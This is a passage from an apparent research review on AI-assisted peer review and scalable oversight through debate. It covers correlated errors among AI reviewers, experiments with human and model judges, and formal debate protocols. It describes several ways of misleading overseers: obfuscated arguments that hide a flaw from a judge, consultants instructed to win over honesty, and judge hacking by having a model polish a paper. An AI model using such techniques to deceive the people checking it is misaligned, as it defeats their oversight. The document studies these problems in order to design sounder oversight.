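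The second critic also adds checking work, because the number of correct claims that are flagged rises from 8 to about 15. If its verdicts are identical to the first critic's, it adds no new flags, and 10% of the unflagged claims are still wrong.

Most pairs of critics fall somewhere between these extremes. If each critic misses a share *m* of the wrong claims, and the correlation between their verdicts on those claims is *r*, the share that both miss is

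$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

Zubeldia and colleagues measured such correlations for pairs of review systems in astrophysics. The correlation was 0.27 between Skepthical and Claude Opus given tools and the detailed prompt. The highest was 0.54, between a public reviewing tool from Stanford and the pooled single models given the one-sentence prompt. The next table applies these two correlations to the imaginary critics and assumes that their false alarms are equally correlated.

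| Correlation between two critics | Wrong claims that both miss, per 100 claims | Share of unflagged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.2 | 4.7% |
| 0.27 | 4.5 | 6.3% |
| 0.54 | 5.8 | 7.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 8.0 | 10.0% |

The same arithmetic shows why a company shouldn't treat "passed review" as a single grade. The calculations below still assume that 20% of claims are wrong and that the critic flags 10% of the right ones, but they use the rates at which real systems found planted errors in astrophysics. If the critic finds 91% of numerical errors, as Claude Opus with tools did, only 2.4% of unflagged numerical claims are wrong. If it finds 18% of citation errors, as GPT-5.5 did with the detailed prompt, about 18.5% of unflagged citations are wrong, compared with 20% before the review.

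An AI reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. The text-only referees that Maier describes objected to 69% of faulty drafts, but also to 63% of corrected ones. If 20% of drafts were faulty, about 17% of those that passed such a referee would be faulty.

Zubeldia and colleagues found that a system that had caught one error in a paper wasn't much more likely to catch another in it, so one good catch doesn't show that a reviewer has read the rest of a report well.

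### Reviewers that miss the same things

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger panel of models gives independent second opinions. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences, then compared the results with the conferences' own reviews and decisions.

A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even with their reviews pooled, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

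Those omissions seem less serious given how much human reviewers miss. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a single human reviewer at ICLR, a machine learning conference, raised 27% of the concerns that the paper's other reviewers had raised, while a GPT model raised 52%. The model also raised more concerns in total, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for humans, and its coverage was about the same as a human's after the researchers adjusted for length. The two studies used different papers and ways of matching comments, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that one model can cover as much as a human reviewer and that adding seven more models increases coverage by less than their number implies.

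The comparison also favours the humans in one respect, because its main measure of omissions treats their reviews as the standard. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that this measure gives the models no credit for real weaknesses that the human reviewers missed.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, as one would expect from the experiments on multi-agent discussion. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

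The researchers also asked nine AI systems to make the final decision on each paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and 5.8% when they read human reviews. The gap is partly due to the conferences having based their decisions on those same human reviews. Even so, a unanimous vote by AI judges can contradict the experts' decision.

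Shared errors aren't limited to models that write reviews. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. In cases where a decision model called Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may come from scoring conventions that the human raters followed but the instructions didn't mention. Even so, using a critic with a very different design doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

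Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

Authors can also exploit the preferences that AI reviewers share. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers of ICLR 2026 papers agreed with one another too much, and that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise the paper's scores. This is a mild form of judge hacking. A company that uses one model to polish a report and another to review it could get a better review even if the analysis hasn't improved.

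Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) increased the number of AI reviewers from four to ten in a study of 20 computer architecture papers. The average number of comments per paper rose from 38 to 94, and false alarms rose from 9 to 29. So about 36% of the additional comments were false alarms, compared with 24% of the comments from the first four reviewers.

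Reviewers may gain more independence from checking different things than from being different models. Skepthical and Claude Opus with tools shared instructions and partly relied on the same family of models. Yet Zubeldia and colleagues found that the correlation between the errors the two systems caught was only about 0.04 for both citation and numerical errors, although it was 0.27 across all types of error. Skepthical had opened the cited papers, while Claude Opus had written its own programs to test the numbers. Wei and colleagues used a panel of more varied models, but the models' errors were still strongly correlated. A company choosing a second critic for the electricity forecast would probably gain more from one that opens the spreadsheet than from another model that reads the same text.

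### Whether debate writes a better review

In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) directly compared debate with a single review. They asked researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that combine the results of earlier studies) to rank three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each would be for improving it. A leading model had written one report in a single pass, and two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, had written the others. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to win.

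The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero). If every author gave a complete ranking, the single pass had an average rank of about 1.6 out of 3, and the debate tools had about 2.2 each. Compared with the single pass, paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for.

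Havranek and Irsova registered their plan for the experiment in advance and hid which system had written each report. They also gave all three reports the same length and template so that the authors couldn't just reward the longest. The fixed format may have put the debate tools at a disadvantage if they had found more faults than the template had room for.

The rankings measure how useful the reports seemed to authors who had already finished their papers. An author can easily recognise a misunderstanding of the paper, but may undervalue an objection that would undermine it. The result gives a company little reason to pay thirty times as much for a debate, but showing which method finds more mistakes would require a test with planted errors.

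Using Gemini as the judge would have led to the opposite advice, with paper-workshop ranked first. Gemini's model family had written none of the reports. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last. Authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first and never last, although they may have favored it because they knew where it came from or because it had helped them publish.

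This disagreement between authors and AI judges weakens some of the strongest claims for AI review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge the human reviews against Claude's. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews were better, but Li argues that editors who hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or referee couldn't judge the reviews' scientific depth.

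Human judges don't all agree with Li either. King and Worthington cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. They also cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Li notes that AAAI-26, an AI conference, added an AI review to the human ones for nearly 23,000 papers, and that authors preferred the AI review in more categories than they preferred the human ones. The top three weaknesses these authors reported in the AI reviews were poor judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length.

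## Whether debate helps people judge claims they cannot check

The authors and editors who rated AI reviews could read the papers themselves, but research on scalable oversight concerns judges who can't check the material directly. In a typical experiment, the judge hears debaters argue for two different answers, and the researchers count how often the judge chooses the right one. The results depend heavily on whether the debaters have evidence that the judge hasn't seen.

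### Two early tests that found no benefit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Hired writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

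The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They alternated between seeing only the story, the story with quotations for both answers, and the story with quotations and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations, and adding the arguments did not help.

One question is about what shows that a space pilot named Si Pond is humble. The right answer is that he doesn't realise people in a smart bar will treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was about his behaviour at a banquet, and the writer defending it quoted real passages in which Pond shows no interest in luxury or prestige. Those passages do make him sound humble, so a real quotation can support a wrong answer.

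In that experiment, the two arguments didn't respond to each other. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers hired writers to rebut the original arguments. They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 in a trial, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. With the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With the arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges should answer only if at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

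People wrote the arguments in both of these experiments, although Quanta Magazine attributes those in a 2022 study of this kind to language models. The results are therefore about the debate format, and the judges could partly check the answer by looking at the story.

### Quoting a story that the judge cannot read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but did not show the judge the story. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

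When people debated, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for an answer chosen at random (p = 0.04). Judges almost always started close to 50–50 because they could not guess the plot of an obscure story. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, since some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

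They also scored each judge's stated probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scores −0.07 for giving 95% to the right answer and −4.32 for giving 95% to the wrong one. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had said 50% and stopped immediately.

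These judges differed from typical lay readers. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, and twelve of them belonged to New York University's debate team. They learned the right answer after every session, which gave them a chance to improve. The two best judges heard 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already given, and it was bad at deceiving judges. They did better when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they noticed its obvious falsehoods.

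*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported a much more favourable result for debates between models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate. Model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The GPT-4 result seems to contradict this because it rests on a different comparison. Judges of GPT-4's debates also finished about 28 points above where they had started, but they did equally well with one inept consultant.

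Khan et al. also found that selecting for more persuasive debaters made non-experts better at identifying the truth. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled people. Judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Persuasive skill seems less dangerous when someone equally skilled can respond, at least when both can quote from the same text.

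### Evidence or better reasoning

A debater who quotes a story that the judge hasn't read may help just by supplying evidence, without improving the judge's reasoning. Parrish and colleagues could separate these effects in their first experiment because they showed some workers quotations without arguments. In that experiment, the quotations provided all the benefit. Michael and colleagues had no such condition, so we can't tell how much the arguments contributed to their ten-point advantage. Elasky and colleagues likewise attribute debate's success in hidden-text experiments to the passages that debaters reveal.

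The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better after debates. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer left out or misused important evidence. In 33%, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which gave nobody a chance to respond. A company could prevent judges from stopping too early by requiring another round before the reader decides.

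Kenton and colleagues tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models in place of human judges. In some tasks the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and in others, such as mathematics and logic, everyone had the same information. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

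A debater might change an analyst's mind about the electricity forecast by quoting a utility company's filing that the analyst has never seen, showing that half the planned servers will replace old machines. But if the analyst already has every source and the dispute is about how quickly chips will become more efficient, there may be no decisive passage to quote. The hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about this second kind of dispute.

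### Judges who already hold an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their topic because many people have firm views about it, whereas hardly anyone has firm views about a short story they haven't read. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

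The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. A judge first marked a claim as true or false, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then marked the claim again. A session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

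| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 points for mainstream judges and under five for sceptics. The difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues report p = 0.2 for it in their text but p < 0.01 in a caption, and the number of sessions is consistent with p = 0.2.

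Debate also improved people's sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.272 before debates and 0.231 afterward, slightly better than always saying 50%. In consultancy their score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

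The comparison has a serious weakness because the debate judges were more careful on average and had more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher, which suggests that they knew little more about the claims, but careful people may learn more from an argument.

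The judges in this experiment also could not see the evidence. The debaters and consultants could cite a collection of web pages, some reliable and some misleading, but the judges had to rely on what the models told them about those pages. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions, but it does not show that debate helps when the judge has the same evidence as the debaters.

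### Unfamiliar science

In their October 2026 study of 507 people, Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text to test whether debate could lead people away from a mistaken belief. Their earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used a model as the judge, and they acknowledged that the model probably couldn't reproduce human judgement on matters where prior beliefs count.

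They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects about which most people have a hunch but little knowledge, such as nuclear fusion, planets outside the solar system and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

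One pair of statements about supersonic aircraft concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, debated for three rounds with at most 100 words per turn.

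The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976, and that the American ban dated from 1973. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A person who has never heard of Concorde learns a decisive fact from this exchange. The argument still has a flaw, because the ban came before the commercial service it supposedly restricted. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but had no experts check them.

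No story was hidden from the participants, but they weren't allowed to look anything up, so the debaters still had knowledge that most participants lacked.

The next table gives accuracy before and after each exchange. The people in the last two rows later discussed the question with others, but their figures come from before that discussion.

| What people did | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
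| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The paper's main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028), while the change after consultancy was not significant. But 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements, where guessing would be right half the time. With 92 people, the margin of error covers roughly 47% to 68%, so this group's final accuracy may have been no better than chance.

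The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, and below chance, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% if reading a debate had merely confused people into guessing again. That probably isn't what happened. Guessing would have made right and wrong answers equally likely to change, but 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it.

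The people in the last two rows of the table provide a further check, because they also read a debate and answered the same question again before talking to anyone. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The combined result is clearly better than chance, but the gain is ten points instead of sixteen.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in another don't prove that the groups differ. In the two main groups, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 points in debate's.

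### What the opponent prevents

Combining the accuracies and answer changes reported in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues shows more precisely what a second debater contributes. The row for Carro and colleagues' debates covers all 324 people.

| Experiment | Right answers that people abandoned | Wrong answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
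| COVID-19 claims, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 16% | 35% |

People corrected their mistakes about as often after consultancy as after debate, but far fewer abandoned a right answer after debate. In both experiments, an opponent seems to have protected people from a misleading adviser more than it helped them find right answers they had missed.

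How much that protection is worth depends on how often a lone adviser would mislead them. In both experiments the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time, and Rahman and colleagues' instructions told it that winning mattered more than honesty. Their judges were right in 83.9% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer and in 37.4% when it defended the wrong one. If a consultant were right a share q of the time and judges reacted in the same way, consultancy would match the 70.1% accuracy of debate when

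$$83.9q + 37.4(1-q) = 70.1$$

which gives q ≈ 0.70. On these figures, a person would do better with a single adviser who is right more than about 70% of the time than with a debate in which one side always defends a falsehood.

However, people might trust a usually reliable adviser more, and so be more likely to accept its rare mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend, their model judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

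### Mistaken beliefs and related questions

In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, people who started with a mistaken general belief improved most. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so even after reading the debate they chose the false statement more often than the true one. Accuracy among people who started with a correct general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The mistaken group had more room to improve, and neither gain was significant on its own.

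Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extends to related questions. Someone who read the debate about American policy, for example, might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these questions was 58.4% after the debate, and they present this as a sign that the benefit transfers.

The reported p-value for that result is 1.0, but the researchers raised their p-values to allow for the many tests they ran, so it doesn't prove that nothing transferred. Still, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. Final accuracy was almost the same in this group as among the people who answered the original question again. The interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the experiment could have missed much lower accuracy on the related questions.

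Confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly, and from 58 to 68 in the main debate group. Among people who read debates, highly confident judgements were more likely to be right than others, but even the most confident 28% were wrong a quarter of the time.

### Several readers instead of one

Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining judges' verdicts. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant.

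The researchers assembled these groups afterwards from answers people had already given separately, so the result is a reanalysis of the debate experiments, not an independent confirmation of them. Weighted voting also did only slightly better than simple voting. It gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for simple voting.

The improvement over a single reader is about what you would expect from majority voting. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 61% of the time. But all three read the same debate, so one misleading argument could fool all of them.

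Discussion did not make groups of people more accurate. After reading a debate, they talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who instead discussed the question with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A company that wants several people to judge a disputed claim should probably collect their votes before they talk, as it should with the AI models that discuss until they agree.

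### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested without instructions about what to believe gained little from reading the same debates.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
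| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. All five of the larger models finished well above the human groups. The paper's title, which says that people correct their judgements through debate "but Weaker AI Models Do Not", could give the impression that people were the better judges. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little new to tell them. This fits Khan et al.'s result, where model judges gained 28 points from debates about a text they couldn't see.

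The order of the arguments also affected the smallest models' judgments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Anyone who uses a small model as a judge should run each debate in both orders.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told models what to believe about each subject. The results were again mixed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving from 50.3% to 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 52.3% to 50.8%. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these results are an uncertain guide to how people respond.

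Rahman and colleagues had more success with such imitation. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time as an ordinary judge, about the same as their human judges. When they gave it their participants' age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew those details. Because personas raised accuracy in this study but did not reliably do so in the other, neither result justifies replacing human judges with models given personas.

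With Claude Sonnet 4 as every judge, Carro and colleagues also found no reliable gain from using seven judges instead of three, and forcing three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models, but each judge in those panels also had a different persona, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

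### How close this is to reading a real report

A lay reader seems to gain from debate when a debater can produce a fact that the reader lacks and can understand, and when a lone adviser might well be wrong. Many disputes about reports meet both conditions. For example, a reader with no technical training can follow the point if one model says that the electricity forecast counts replacement servers as new ones and quotes the passage that proves it. Software should check the quotation, as it did for Michael and colleagues' judges. Without that check, the reader is more like Rahman and colleagues' judges, who had to trust each side's account of its sources.

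Other parts of the experiments look less like an analyst's work. Every judge knew that exactly one of two answers was right, so a judge who caught one side in a falsehood could safely choose the other. With forecasts, both sides can be wrong. If one debater argues that electricity use will double by 2030 and another that it will grow by half, even with a fatal flaw in the first argument, use could still grow by 80%, or hardly at all.

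The researchers also chose which questions were debated, whereas an analyst with a long report has to choose among hundreds of claims and may overlook the one that matters. The claims were also simple, and no one in these experiments judged anything like a forecast built from dozens of assumptions. Carro and colleagues note that their questions are hard because the subject is unfamiliar, not because the reasoning has many steps.

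Unlike most of these judges, real readers can look things up. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues compared debate with giving people a search engine and the same amount of time. Until someone does, an analyst with 11 minutes to check a doubtful figure has no evidence that reading a debate about it works better than opening the source.

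## Rules of debate under which the honest side should win

In the experiments with human judges, debaters could argue more or less as they pleased, and judges often chose the wrong answer even when one debater was honest. Theorists instead treat debate as a game, like chess, and look for rules under which an honest debater can always win. In their proofs, they assume a judge who answers very small questions correctly and work out how large a question a debate can then settle.

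### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

Irving and colleagues illustrated their 2018 argument with prime numbers. Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are below a million. The judge can tell whether any one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million. The correct count is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500.

The rules make Alice split her count into two parts that add up to it. She might say that 41,538 of the primes are below 500,000 and 36,962 are above. Since her total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too, and Bob picks the upper one. Alice splits that count in the same way, Bob again picks a wrong half, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. If Alice has to claim that 777,777 is prime, the judge divides it by 7, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the right count, she could have split it correctly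 every time, and Bob could not have picked a wrong part.

Computer scientists call a procedure *polynomial-time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is their rough standard for what is practical. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle only fairly easy problems. If a debater may show the judge a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as large sudokus. If an opponent may object to the solution, the judge can settle still harder problems, and each further exchange extends the range again.

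Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play and enough turns, a debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

The paper calls the theorem an analogy, because perfect play may take more computing power than any real model has. For example, Bob could pick the wrong half each time only because he could count the primes himself.

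### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics problems under rules of this kind, dishonest debaters at first dodged questions and changed what their words meant as the argument went on. To stop the shifting meanings, the researchers added *cross-examination*. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a saved copy of the model that made a statement, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate stood in for the copy. An analyst could borrow this method by asking a separate copy of the drafting model what "data centre" covers in the electricity forecast, without telling it why the question matters.

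Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published those primes, but a quick test proves that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors lie. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges this way, the honest debater would in effect have to factor the number to pick a false claim every time.

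Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is unusually hard. But they also describe a way to hide a flaw in other arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can then split each assertion the same way, using new statements, which gives four parts, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 parts, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. An honest opponent who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can do no better.

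Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about physics took around 30 steps to get less than halfway. At the steps simple enough to judge, the two sides' estimates differed by at most four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%), so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An experienced physicist might sense that the dishonest argument takes a strange route but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

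Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. Random checking would do so if the argument is short enough, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Under its rules, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw among unexplained parts, because Bob can go through every step. The honest debater needs only a little more computing than the work itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with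 the length of the argument.

In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She searches the literature, leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks and measured final exam results, and combines what remains. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of opinion, so Alice predicts how many people would agree with her about each study. Suppose she leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

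This works only if small changes in the raters' answers don't affect the conclusion too much. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras measure this sensitivity with a number K. If K is 2, a shift of one percentage point in raters' answers to the individual questions can change the probability of a given conclusion by at most two points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K.

The number of judgements required doesn't grow, but it is still large. In the protocol as printed, the judge collects 192 × (150K)² × log 100 judgements of the disputed step, which is more than eight million even when K is 1. The proof may well require far more judgements than necessary, but no company would pay for the procedure as written.

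If the judge's answers don't vary, one judgement is enough, and the judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits (single zeros and ones) that the judge must look at. Picture a calculation as a million tiny steps, each of which combines two bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names a step that he says is wrong. Twenty bits are enough to number a million steps, so the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means. The judge then reads Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23. For a calculation of any length,

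$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2(\text{number of steps}) + 3$$

Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit to the number the judge reads. The paper also proves that if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and choosing the bits at random barely lowers this minimum. The paper's conclusion goes too far when it gives "around 20" bits as enough for a million-bit input however complex the problem, because by the paper's own formula, a calculation with a billion billion steps could take 63.

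These figures cover only the judge's reading. Alice still writes out every step, and the proof again gives both debaters unlimited computing power. A bit is also far smaller than anything an analyst would read. But the same idea applies to a spreadsheet. If Bob points to one cell in the electricity forecast, the analyst can check that cell's formula and the cells that feed it, however large the workbook is.

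The main weakness of this approach is that it requires Alice to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model may reach its answer by shortcuts learned from its entire training data, and that a version in steps a person could check might be too long for the model to produce. Alice could instead give an outline and expand only the parts that Bob disputes, but then she could fill it with parts that neither debater can check, and obfuscated arguments would return. The post suggests that Bob could test whether problems of that kind can be solved by challenging Alice with similar ones he has made up and already knows the answers to. This works only in some cases.

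### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the outline but changes Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction.

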